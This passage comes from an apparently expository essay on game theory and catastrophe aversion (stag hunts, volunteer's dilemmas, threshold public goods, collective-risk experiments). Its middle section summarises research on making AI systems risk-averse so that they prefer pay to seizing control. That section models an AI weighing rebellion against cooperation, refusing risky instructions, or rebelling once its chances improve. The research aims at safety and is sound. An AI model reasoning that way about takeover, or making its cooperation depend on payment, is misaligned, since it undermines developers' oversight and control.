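The danger grows further when neither town knows the other's $k$. Suppose one town in ten would attack regardless, and the rest have values of $k$ spread evenly between 0 and 100. At $L = 200$, a 10% chance of attack is enough to make towns with $k$ below 10 attack as well, which raises the chance to 19%. Towns with $k$ below 19 then attack too, which raises it to 27%, and the process continues until every town attacks. At $L = 100$, the chance levels off at about 18%. Doubling the fear of a flood therefore raises the chance of attack from about 18% to 100%, even though nine towns in ten would hold back if they were sure their neighbour would not attack.

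In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons without knowing how inclined the other is to arm. Almost every type of player would prefer that neither arm, but a few would arm regardless. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under some conditions the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one. But if the chance of meeting a player who would arm regardless is small enough, nonbinding talks before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely.

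Greater fear of a catastrophe does less to justify an attack that could itself cause one. If sabotage also had a 5% chance of flooding the town that attempted it, even a town with an enormous $L$ should hold back unless it saw about a 10% chance of being attacked. The town would be comparing the probability of a flood if it attacks with the probability if it doesn't, as it does when the wall is unreliable.

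### A prisoner's dilemma that fear can end

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because holding back is better even if the other player is certain to cooperate. But risk aversion can change the players' incentives enough to make cooperation possible. Endres and Ohl (2003) found this in *International Environmental Cooperation with Risk Aversion*, which studies countries facing a prisoner's dilemma over protecting a shared environment.

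Doubling $L$ ended the earlier two-town dilemma, and a CARA utility function can end it too. Let the chance of a burst start at 10%, with each payment still costing 1 and removing one percentage point, and let a flood cost 75 in money. The table gives the certain loss that a town would consider as bad as each outcome, first if it is risk-neutral and then if it has CARA utility with $a = 0.02$:

| | Risk-neutral | $a = 0.02$ |
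|---|---|---|
| Neither pays | 7.50 | 14.94 |
| Only this town pays | 7.75 | 14.63 |
| Only the neighbour pays | 6.75 | 13.63 |
| Both pay | 7.00 | 13.29 |

The risk-neutral town does better by not paying, whatever its neighbour does, but the risk-averse town does better by paying. The money at stake is the same in both columns, so the dilemma disappears only because the second town cares more about the risk. Paying makes sense for that town because each payment reduces the payer's own risk even if nobody else contributes. If payments reduced risk only when both towns paid, a risk-averse town that could buy its own wall would be back in the stag hunt.

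### When acting alone is the gamble

In the stag hunt, cooperating is riskier than acting alone. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill consider the reverse case in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' could try to seize control, which might bring it enormous resources but might fail, or it could keep working for modest pay. They argue that developers should try to make AI systems risk-averse, so that the systems prefer the pay.

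Suppose the system expects a rebellion to succeed with probability $s$ and expects to receive its pay with probability $q$. Failure of either kind leaves it with nothing. Its utility from wealth $w$ is $1 - e^{-aw}$, which never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most $s$. Pay of $x$ is worth $q(1 - e^{-ax})$. The system therefore prefers to cooperate, however large the prize for rebellion, if

$$x > \frac{1}{a}\ln\left(\frac{q}{q-s}\right).$$

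With $a = 0.01$ per dollar, $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.51$, this gives the 394 dollars mentioned earlier, or about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future income at 10% a year. If it were 90% sure of being paid, 82 dollars would be enough. A risk-neutral system with an even chance of taking the whole universe would want more than half of it to cooperate, even if the payment were certain.

The inequality can also give the trust needed for a particular payment. With an even chance of successful rebellion, the system must expect to receive its pay with at least these probabilities:

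| Payment | Smallest $q$ |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.791 |
| $200 | 0.578 |
| $394 | 0.510 |
| $800 | 0.500 |

A larger payment can make up for some lack of trust, but no payment is enough if $q$ is below $s$, meaning that the system trusts its employer less than it trusts its own chances of winning. The same limit applies to anyone else who tries to hire it. As Forethought points out, if the system trusts an outsider's word less than the developers', the outsider may be unable to outbid them at any price.

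### Preventing a catastrophe or making it less bad

Forethought argues that an agent strongly averse to catastrophe cares almost as much about making a catastrophe somewhat less bad as about preventing it. Forethought makes this point in response to the idea that such an agent might want control so that it can prevent catastrophe. In Forethought's example, an AI system wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. The system's utility is $1 - e^{-0.01n}$, where $n$ is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. There is a 20% chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding, which would prevent the disaster. Pay has a 51% chance of arriving, and would not prevent the disaster but would buy 394 blue paperclips.

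| | Full disaster | Disaster softened by pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 10% | 0% |
| Cooperate | 9.8% | 10.2% |

The system prefers to cooperate, even though cooperating doubles the total chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. With this utility function, 394 blue paperclips make a disaster about 51 times less bad, so a 10.2% chance of disaster with the paperclips is about as bad as a 0.2% chance without them. Cooperating also carries a 9.8% chance of disaster without the paperclips, so overall it is as bad as a 9.998% chance of that outcome, compared with 10% for rebelling. The margin is tiny at 394 dollars, but higher pay would bring the 9.998% down towards 9.8%.

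The argument depends on pay that the system can still use after the disaster, as a town can still use boats and food after a flood. If the disaster also destroyed whatever the pay had bought, the system would compare a 20% risk with a 10% risk, and would favour rebellion because of its aversion to catastrophe.

A catastrophe-averse system might also refuse any instruction that raised the risk of disaster. Forethought replies that pay allows some increase here too. If the system has a probability $m$ of receiving and using its pay in a disaster, it will accept an increase in the total risk by a factor of roughly $1/(1-m)$, which is 2 at $m = 50\%$ and 10 at $m = 90\%$. But if the risk starts very low, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the system would then comply only if $m$ were above 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill concede that pay does not fully solve the problem. They advise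 against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare, since such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

They also consider whether a system would seize control to make the long-run future more predictable. A few extra paperclips now could change which people are born later and what they build, so giving the system even a modest number makes the future uncertain. In their example, where a successful rebellion yields 1,000 paperclips, this consideration raises the number required for cooperation from 392.95 to at most 393.18. The increase is small because rebellion might fail, which would leave the system facing the same uncertainty.

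Thornley and MacAskill accept that the proposal gives no protection against a system so powerful that it is more confident of winning than of being paid. They hope that earlier, weaker systems would reveal their real goals in return for payment and help make later ones safe. But a very cautious system might refuse such a deal because revealing its goals is also risky, or it might take the payment and rebel once its chances improved. For a deal to last, its expected value to the system must stay above that of rebellion as the system becomes more capable.

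### Whether trained caution carries over to high stakes

Developers can afford to train a system on small gambles, but they need its caution to hold when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse at low stakes, then offered it hypothetical choices in which the largest prizes were astronomically bigger. Before training, it chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2% of the time at those stakes. Afterwards the rate depended on the method:

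| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. But the model still took the gamble in three cases out of ten, and they conclude that the method is not yet a dependable failsafe. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are indirect evidence of what a model would do with a real chance to seize a fortune.

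In a follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught the attitude as a character trait. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if they always had such a description in front of them. The training used open-ended situations rather than the numerical menus of the test. One test question gives the model 70,000 dollars and a choice of two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning 28,000 dollars and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of winning 890,000 dollars and a 22% chance of losing everything. A risk-neutral agent takes the second, but an agent with $a = 0.01$ takes the first because it has the smaller chance of ruin.

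On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases when the researchers changed the format of the questions, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on the original format. On two Gemma models, character training had no such advantage. One of the Gemma models also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles in every question designed to test for this. Such excess caution matters for cooperation because too high an $a$ made the 10-dollar theft attractive in the earlier example. As a side effect, all four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which could make a promise of later payment less persuasive.

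## How group size changes the value of contributing

A town with one neighbour only has to judge whether that neighbour will pay, but a town in a valley of many has to judge how many others will. Its own payment makes a difference only when exactly $M-1$ others pay.

### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose that nobody sells walls and that the dam is certain to burst if the repair fails. Paying always costs $c$, and it saves $L$ only when the town is pivotal. The town should therefore pay when

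$$L \times P(\text{pivotal}) > c.$$

If a failed repair might not cause a flood, $rL$ replaces $L$, as before. When each of the other towns pays with probability $x$, independently of the rest, the chance of being pivotal is

$$P(\text{pivotal}) = \binom{N-1}{M-1}\,x^{M-1}(1-x)^{N-M}.$$

Here $x^{M-1}$ is the chance that a particular set of $M-1$ towns all pay, and $(1-x)^{N-M}$ is the chance that none of the remaining towns pays. The first term is the number of possible sets.

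Take ten towns, of which five must pay, with $x = 0.5$. There are 126 ways for exactly four of the other nine to pay, each with a probability of 1 in 512, so the chance of being pivotal is about 0.25. With $c = 1$, the town should pay if $L$ is above about 4. With 100 towns, of which 50 must pay, the chance falls to about 0.08 and the town should pay if $L$ is above about 12.6. Ten times as many towns have only tripled the required $L$, but that is because $x$ happens to match the share of towns that must pay. Other values of $x$ give very different results:

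| Chance that each other town pays | 10 towns, 5 must pay | 100 towns, 50 must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.009 |

In a large group, individual choices mostly average out. At $x = 0.3$, about 30 of the 100 towns will pay, and the number will almost never get near 50. Paying would be justified for a town only if $L$ were at least about 46,000.

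Few towns could estimate $x$ precisely enough to use this table. If a town has no idea what $x$ is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its chance of being pivotal is exactly $1/N$, whatever the threshold. It should then pay if $L$ is more than $N$ times $c$, which is 10 times $c$ in a valley of ten towns and 100 times $c$ in a valley of a hundred. This rule is a better starting point than a guess at $x$, because a wrong guess can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

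The pivotality rule compares paying with doing nothing. A town that can buy a wall must also compare paying with building, and paying is better only if the chance that the repair fails despite its payment is below $(d-c)/L$. With ten towns, five of which must pay, and a wall costing 5, the town should pay when $x$ lies in these ranges:

| Catastrophe loss $L$ | No wall | Wall for sale |
|---|---|---|
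| 100 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 to 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

Above each range, enough of the others will almost certainly pay, so the town should free-ride. Below it, the town should build a wall if it can and do nothing otherwise. Greater fear widens the range at both ends if the town can't build a wall, but moves both ends up if it can. In the second case, a more frightened town is less willing to free-ride but also less willing to rely on its neighbours.

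### When one contributor is enough

If one payment is enough to mend the dam ($M = 1$), the towns face a volunteer's dilemma. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the game to model situations in which responsibility is so widely shared that nobody acts. Neither choice is always best, because a town should pay if nobody else will and hold back if somebody else will.

The game has $N$ equilibria in which one town pays and the rest do nothing, but towns that cannot talk to each other have no way to settle on one of them. Game theorists therefore usually study the equilibrium in which every town pays with the same probability. A town will leave its choice to chance only if paying and holding back are equally good, which requires the chance of being pivotal to equal $c/L$. With $M = 1$, a town is pivotal when all the others abstain. If each abstains with probability $q$, then

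$$q^{N-1} = \frac{c}{L}, \quad \text{so} \quad q = \left(\frac{c}{L}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

The chance that nobody acts is $q^N$, or $(c/L)^{N/(N-1)}$. At $L = 100$ this gives:

| Towns | Chance that each abstains | Chance that nobody pays | Average number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.0095 | 4.5 |

A flood is about sixty times as likely with ten towns as with two. More towns could pay, but each is so much less likely to pay that the overall risk rises. As the number of towns grows, the chance of a flood approaches $c/L$, or 0.01.

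Each town's expected utility is $-c$ at every group size. A town can guarantee its safety by paying 1, which gives it a utility of $-c$, and because it is indifferent between paying and holding back, holding back has the same expected utility. A town therefore gains nothing from the presence of the other nine. Diekmann likewise found that a player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is no higher than under the maximin strategy of always volunteering.

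For ten towns the total expected cost is 10, of which about 4 is payments and 6 is flood losses. If the towns drew lots and the loser paid, the total would be 1 and each town's expected utility would be $-c/N$. The difference, $c(1 - 1/N)$ per town, is the value of coordination. For the whole valley, it is 9 with ten towns and 99 with a hundred. The lottery doesn't need enforcing if everyone sees the result, because the losing town knows that nobody else will pay and would rather lose 1 than $L$. This fits Diekmann's conclusion that the question of a rational strategy has a definitive answer only when the players can communicate freely.

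The value of coordination does not depend on $L$. If $L$ rises from 100 to 1,000 in a valley of ten towns, each town pays 54% of the time instead of 40%, and the chance of a flood falls from 0.6% to 0.05%. The expected flood losses fall by about as much as the payments rise, so every town's expected utility is still −1. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) concludes from this kind of model that making failure more damaging makes it more likely that somebody prevents it, so deliberately running a risk can benefit society without harming the individual. A council that acted on this conclusion would rely heavily on the towns responding as the model predicts. If they were slow to notice the greater danger, the council would only have made the flood worse.

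In this model, one volunteer can do the whole job, so the effort of any others is wasted. But if volunteers can share the work, a larger group may do better. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes that the cost of volunteering falls exponentially with the number of volunteers, and finds that the chance of success can rise with group size if that cost is low enough.

### Why large groups usually find a volunteer

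In experiments, large groups do much better than the equilibrium predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as expected, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups in a game that people played only once. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. In equilibrium, a group of about 100 would have no volunteer roughly half the time at the lower cost and 80% of the time at the higher one. The actual rates of volunteering were:

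| Group size | Cost of 5 euros | Cost of 8 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

Among the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher, but every group of 15 or more had at least one. Although there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, the largest groups succeeded by a wide margin, with about 20 volunteers in each when one would have been enough.

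In a field experiment, group size made no detectable difference to whether individuals volunteered. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate forum comments, including for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer to rate another 30. If anyone in a team agreed, every member got a bonus of 0.90 euros. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Most had noticed their team's size, since about 93% could recall it afterwards.

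The workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought somebody else on the team would, whereas a player who cared only about the bonus should have been less likely to. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look selfish, to themselves or to their employer. When the researchers told other workers that the extra ratings had no use beyond the payment, group size did affect volunteering. Mending a dam has a purpose, so this is some reason to expect towns to behave better than the equilibrium predicts. However, about 150 people in a team of 300 volunteered for a job that needed only one.

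Goeree and colleagues explain their results by adding random "noise" to the players' choices. In a large group, a little noise can make it very likely that at least one player contributes. If each of 100 towns independently has a 5% chance of paying, the chance that none pays is about 0.6%.

Extreme caution can have the same effect. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, considers groups with some members who follow maximin. In the earlier dam example, a maximin town didn't pay for a repair because it might pay and the repair might still fail. With $M = 1$, a payment is certain to work, so a maximin town always pays. Any group with at least one such member is therefore sure to succeed, and a large group is likely to have one.

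Ordinary members may overestimate how many others follow maximin and wrongly rely on them to volunteer. In one of Guha's examples, where $L$ is 10 times $c$, ordinary members expect 20% of the group to follow maximin. In a group of six, they count on at least one such person among the other five and stop volunteering. If the true share is only 10%, there is a 40% chance that nobody volunteers, compared with 6.3% in the standard equilibrium. Guha's review of earlier experiments suggests that such mistakes would be easy to make, since estimates of the share of people with maximin preferences range from about 5% to 53%.

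Guha lets the share of maximin members vary, but in her model a 10% share guarantees one such member in a group of ten. If members came at random from a population in which 10% follow maximin, about 35% of groups of ten would have none. Large enough groups would still usually succeed, but they would have to be larger than in her model.

### When everyone must contribute

If the repair needs money from every town, so that $M = N$, a single hold-out is enough to ruin it. The same is true when safety depends on every agent refraining from a dangerous act. A town is pivotal when all the others pay, which happens with probability $x^{N-1}$. Without a wall for sale, it should pay if

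$$x > \left(\frac{c}{L}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

If it can buy a wall, it should pay if

$$x \geq \left(1 - \frac{d-c}{L}\right)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

At $L = 100$ and $d = 5$, the town must trust each of the others at least this much:

| Towns | No wall | Wall for sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.9996 |

Greater fear still lowers the confidence a town needs in each neighbour if it has no wall, and raises it if it has one. At $L = 1{,}000$ with ten towns, the requirement falls to 0.46 without a wall and rises to 0.9996 with one. Adding towns raises both requirements. In a group of 100, even a town with no other protection should pay only if it is about 95% sure that each neighbour will pay.

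The 5% of unpredictable behaviour that helped in the volunteer's dilemma makes failure almost certain when every town must contribute. If each of 100 towns independently has a 5% chance of not contributing, the chance that they all contribute is about 0.6%.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports laboratory experiments on groups with this problem. Its weakest-link game is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. In the version later used in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff rises by 20 cents for each step up in the group's lowest number and falls by 10 cents for each step up in the player's own number. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player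 who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses 30 cents.

Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects the others to pick one of those too. Compared with picking 1, picking 7 gains 60 cents if everybody else picks it and loses 60 cents otherwise, so it requires at least an even chance that they all will. In a pair, that means 50% trust in one person. In a group of 16, it means about 95% trust in each of 15 people. Weber collected results from several experiments with similar payoffs, showing the lowest number in each group by the fifth round. They appear here beside the trust that each group size requires:

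| Group size | Trust needed in each other player | Groups whose lowest number was 7 | Groups whose lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | about 0.91 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | about 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

Everyone did best when everyone picked 7, so no group member gained by letting the others do the work. Doubt about the other players was enough to make cooperation collapse. Repeating the game did not help either. Van Huyck and colleagues ran the seven largest groups, and in all of them the lowest number picked was 1 in every round after the third. Weber adds that large groups still find coordination difficult when members can communicate.

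Weber wanted to know how large firms and communities coordinate, and suspected that most had started small. He had pairs play the game first, then added people a few at a time until each group had 12 members. When newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds, and everyone knew this, several groups kept their lowest number above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group that started with 12 members got above 1, nor did any group whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

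The valley could copy this by having two or three towns maintain a shared levee and letting others join once they had seen it work. That takes time, and there may not be enough if the dam is weakening. Players in the experiment also risked only cents. A town that can buy a wall needs 99.5% trust in each of its nine neighbours when $L = 100$, far more than Weber's players needed.

### Thresholds in between

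Most shared defences need more than one contributor but fewer than all. Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed this general case in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984) and found that there is always an equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute. But as in the volunteer's dilemma, people who cannot communicate don't know which of them should contribute.

*Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyzes the case where everyone instead contributes with the same probability $x$. For thresholds above one, nobody contributing is always an equilibrium, because a lone payment would be wasted. If $L$ is large enough, there are two more equilibria, at the values of $x$ where the chance of being pivotal equals $c/L$. With ten towns, five of which must pay, and $L = 100$, these values are 0.11 and 0.82, the ends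 of the range in which a town without a wall should pay.

Only the higher rate, 82%, is stable. If towns pay slightly less often than that, paying becomes the better choice and the rate recovers. If they pay less than 11% of the time, paying is not worthwhile and the rate falls to zero.

Nöldeke and Peña prove that when the threshold stays fixed and the group grows, each member contributes less often at the higher equilibrium, the group succeeds less often, and each member's expected payoff falls. Beyond a critical group size, this equilibrium may disappear. In their example, six people must contribute and each would gain five times what contributing costs. The largest group that can sustain contributions has 22 members, and in a group of 23 nobody contributes.

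Catastrophe-averse agents are less exposed to this collapse. In the valley, that example corresponds to $L = 5$. At $L = 6$, the equilibrium with contributions would persist however many towns there were. The chance of success would still fall as the valley grew, but it would level off above zero.

A different problem arises if the threshold grows with the group. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that equilibria in which people contribute at random "disappear" in large groups, and Nöldeke and Peña note that this always happens when the threshold is a fixed share of the group. If half the towns must contribute, a town's chance of being pivotal is at most about $0.8/\sqrt{N}$. At $L = 100$, this bound stays above $c/L$ until there are roughly 6,400 towns, so the problem is unlikely to arise among the towns in a valley but could easily arise among a country's households, even if they greatly fear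 catastrophe.

The threshold can also grow with the group. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, study groups that succeed as long as no more than a fixed number of members shirk. In one example, a hacker attacks an organisation only if enough employees have left a way in. For a group of a given size, this is the same game as before, but each additional member raises the threshold by one.

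If contributing requires a small enough sacrifice, the share of members who contribute in the better equilibrium rises with group size and approaches 100%. When the sacrifice is a tenth of the benefit, the success rate in very large groups is about 99.4% if the group can tolerate one shirker and 93.7% if it can tolerate four.

The table compares the two kinds of threshold at $L = 100$, without walls:

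| | 5 must pay: 10 towns | 5 must pay: 100 towns | All but 4 must pay: 10 towns | All but 4 must pay: 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each town pays | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a flood | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Each town's expected loss | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Trust below which payments collapse | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

A large valley is less likely to flood when nearly every town must pay for the repair, because each town knows that few can skip paying. But that equilibrium becomes much more fragile as the number of towns grows. With ten towns, payments recover as long as each town expects the others to pay at least 18% of the time, but with a hundred, payments collapse if that expectation falls below 89%. Peña and colleagues prove that the range of starting points that lead to cooperation shrinks towards zero as the group grows. A large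 group that needs almost all its members can therefore have an excellent record of success and still fail after a single rumour that others won't pay.

Coordination remains valuable at intermediate thresholds. If five towns must pay and the towns draw lots to choose them, each town's expected cost is 0.5 with ten towns and 0.05 with a hundred, compared with 1.16 and 1.45 without coordination. As in the volunteer's dilemma, a town picked by lot has no reason to back out as long as it believes the other four will pay.

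All these equilibria assume that the members are identical and know each other's costs and losses. Real towns don't meet these assumptions, and Nöldeke and Peña point out that private information can reverse some of the results. They cite a version of the volunteer's dilemma in which people know only their own costs and benefits, and expected payoffs rise with group size, perhaps because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the job at low cost or badly needs it done.

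## Free-riding when everyone stands to lose

In the dam examples, a town decides once whether to pay its whole share. Members of a real group often pay in instalments and can see what the others are paying before they pay more. This gives free riders more opportunity, because a town can skip a payment or two and hope that another town makes up the difference in time. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, built a laboratory game around this problem, and later researchers have used its rules to study people, simulated populations and language models.

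### The rules and the equilibria

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it holds less, they all lose their remaining units with probability $r$. Contributions are never refunded. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

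Let $x_i$ be the total that player $i$ pays and $X$ the size of the pool. The player's expected winnings are

$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \geq 120,\\ (1-r)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120. \end{cases}$$

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, work out the Nash equilibria. Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever $r$ is below 1, because one player can add at most 40 of the 120 units needed, and paying alone would only leave that player with less to keep. No other outcome that misses the target is an equilibrium, since anyone who had paid something would have done better to keep it. A pool of more than 120 isn't one either, because somebody could have paid 2 units less and still been safe.

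That leaves pools of exactly 120. Here every contributor is pivotal. A player who has paid $x_i$ keeps $40 - x_i$ for certain, but by paying nothing would have sunk the group and expected $40(1-r)$. Paying is at least as good when

$$x_i \leq 40r.$$

An equal share of 20 passes this test if $r$ is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, no division of the target works, because six players who will each pay less than 20 cannot raise 120. Above 0.5, unequal divisions work too. When $r = 0.9$, each player would pay up to 36 rather than let the group fail, so three players could pay 36, a fourth could pay 12, and the other two could pay nothing. Huynh and colleagues also prove that spreading the payments over ten rounds does not change the possible equilibrium totals.

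A 50% risk is also the point at which the target becomes worth reaching for players who care only about average winnings. If they split the cost equally, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 36 at a 10% risk but only 4 at a 90% risk. A group that pays to meet the target therefore loses money on average when the risk is 10%. Meeting it at 90% leaves the group five times better off, but paying nothing is still an equilibrium, as hunting hares is in a stag hunt. Players also have conflicting interests over how to split the cost, because the player who pays least in any one group ends up with the most.

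### What aversion to catastrophe changes

These calculations treat the loss of everything as no worse than its cash value. Suppose instead that each player suffers an extra penalty $K$ if the catastrophe strikes. A player who lets the group down now expects $40(1-r) - rK$, so equal shares are an equilibrium when

$$20 \geq 40(1-r) - rK, \quad \text{or} \quad r \geq \frac{20}{40+K}.$$

In the terms used for the towns, the contribution cost $c$ is 20 and the catastrophe loss $L$ is $40 + K$, so the condition is again $rL \geq c$. With no penalty, the critical risk is 0.5, as before. It falls to 0.1 at $K = 160$, four times a player's savings, and to 0.02 at $K = 960$.

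Nobody contributing remains an equilibrium no matter how large the penalty is. If the other five players pay nothing, the sixth cannot reach the target alone, and the risk of suffering $K$ is the same whether that player pays or not. Aversion to catastrophe therefore makes success possible at lower risks but does not ensure it. In the two-town prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, greater fear was enough to ensure cooperation, because each town's payment helped even if the other paid nothing.

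The penalty does reduce the trust a player needs. Suppose a player believes that the other five will each pay 20 with probability $p$, and that otherwise they will all pay nothing. Paying 20 is then at least as good as paying nothing when

$$p \geq \frac{20(1-r)}{r(20+K)}.$$

The smallest values of $p$ are:

| Risk $r$ | $K = 0$ | $K = 160$ | $K = 960$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never worth paying | 1.00 | 0.18 |
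| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Players cannot buy private protection in the game, so fear of catastrophe affects their choice in the same way as it did for the town that could not buy a wall. Over ten rounds, a player could also stop paying once it was clear that the others would not pay, so they lost even less money if they had been wrong to trust them.

At a 90% risk, then, even a player with no special fear of catastrophe needs only 11% confidence in the others. The table leaves out the possibility that the others will pay more than their shares. Suppose the player sees a 50% chance of being needed, a 40% chance that the others will cover the whole target, and a 10% chance that the group will fail regardless. With $K = 0$, paying gains 16 in the first case, loses 20 in the second and loses 2 on average in the third, so the player is slightly better off free-riding.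 With $K = 160$, paying when needed gains 160 instead of 16, so the player should clearly pay.

Fear can also shift the cost onto the people who feel it, because others can easily free-ride on a player whose fear is well known. The most a player will pay to save the group is now $r(40+K)$, or all 40 units if that is less. At a 30% risk, a player with $K = 0$ will pay no more than 12, so six such players will never reach the target. If two of them are replaced by players with $K = 160$, who would give everything they have, the group can succeed. But even if the other four pay their maximum of 12, the two frightened players must pay 36 each.

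A curved utility function gives much the same results. With constant relative risk aversion of strength $\gamma$, Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player would pay 20 to remove a 10% risk if $\gamma$ is at least 0.85. At that strength, losing 40 is ten times as bad as losing 20, the same ratio as at $K = 160$. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the player would pay 20 to remove any risk, however small, which is the same problem that unlimited penalties cause.

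### What people do

Milinski and colleagues ran the game at three levels of risk. Half the groups reached the target when failure carried a 90% risk, one in ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Each player had up to 40 euros of real money at stake. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran the 90% version, explains that a successful group's payments went towards a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so a player who cared about the climate had a small extra reason to pay.

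The direction of these results fits the theory, but the 90% groups did badly. Each player in a failed group could expect to keep a tenth of what was left, whereas paying equal shares would have guaranteed 20 euros. The failures at 10% are easier to defend, since players who wanted the most money on average should not have paid. They are also weak evidence about $K$. Even if every player had a penalty of 160, the group could still have ended up in the equilibrium where nobody pays, and few people would regard losing 40 euros as a catastrophe.

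Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, added fines and varied the number of players. They put 720 students at Wenzhou University in China into groups of two, five or ten. Each student started with 20 units and could pay 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. The target was 10 units per member, and a group that missed it usually had a 50% chance of losing its savings. In some sessions, anyone who paid nothing in a round also risked a fine of 3 units. Imposing each fine cost another unit, which the whole group shared. The average student paid:

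| Group size | No fines | Fines certain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.58 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 4.79 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 4.03 | 10.25 |

Jiang and colleagues found that, without fines, groups of five succeeded about as often as Milinski's groups of six had at the same risk. A 50% risk is the critical value when $K = 0$, so a student who wanted only to maximise average winnings had no reason to pay even if all the others were certain to. Larger groups failed more often. This result is more informative, because an equal share cost the same and protected the same savings in every group, and only the number of people a student had to rely on changed. Larger groups usually did better in the volunteer's dilemma because one helper was enough, but here the target grew with the group.

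Fines worked only when they were nearly certain. In a group of five, skipping a payment saved 1 unit and risked a loss of 3.2, counting the student's share of the cost of the fine, so paying was cheaper once the chance of a fine passed about 31%, whatever the rest of the group did. Students still skipped 86 payments when the chance was 60%, 18 when it was 80% and 4 when it was certain. The student expected a fine in only 19 of those 86 cases, although 43 of them led to one. Students who expected a fine had presumably paid, so this doesn't show that the whole group underestimated the risk, but a warning has to persuade the people most inclined to think they will avoid a fine.

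When fines were certain, none of the groups of ten failed. A student could avoid the fine by paying, without trusting anyone else, whereas avoiding the collective loss depended on the other nine. This may be why groups succeeded with a fine of 3 units when a 50% chance of losing everything had not been enough.

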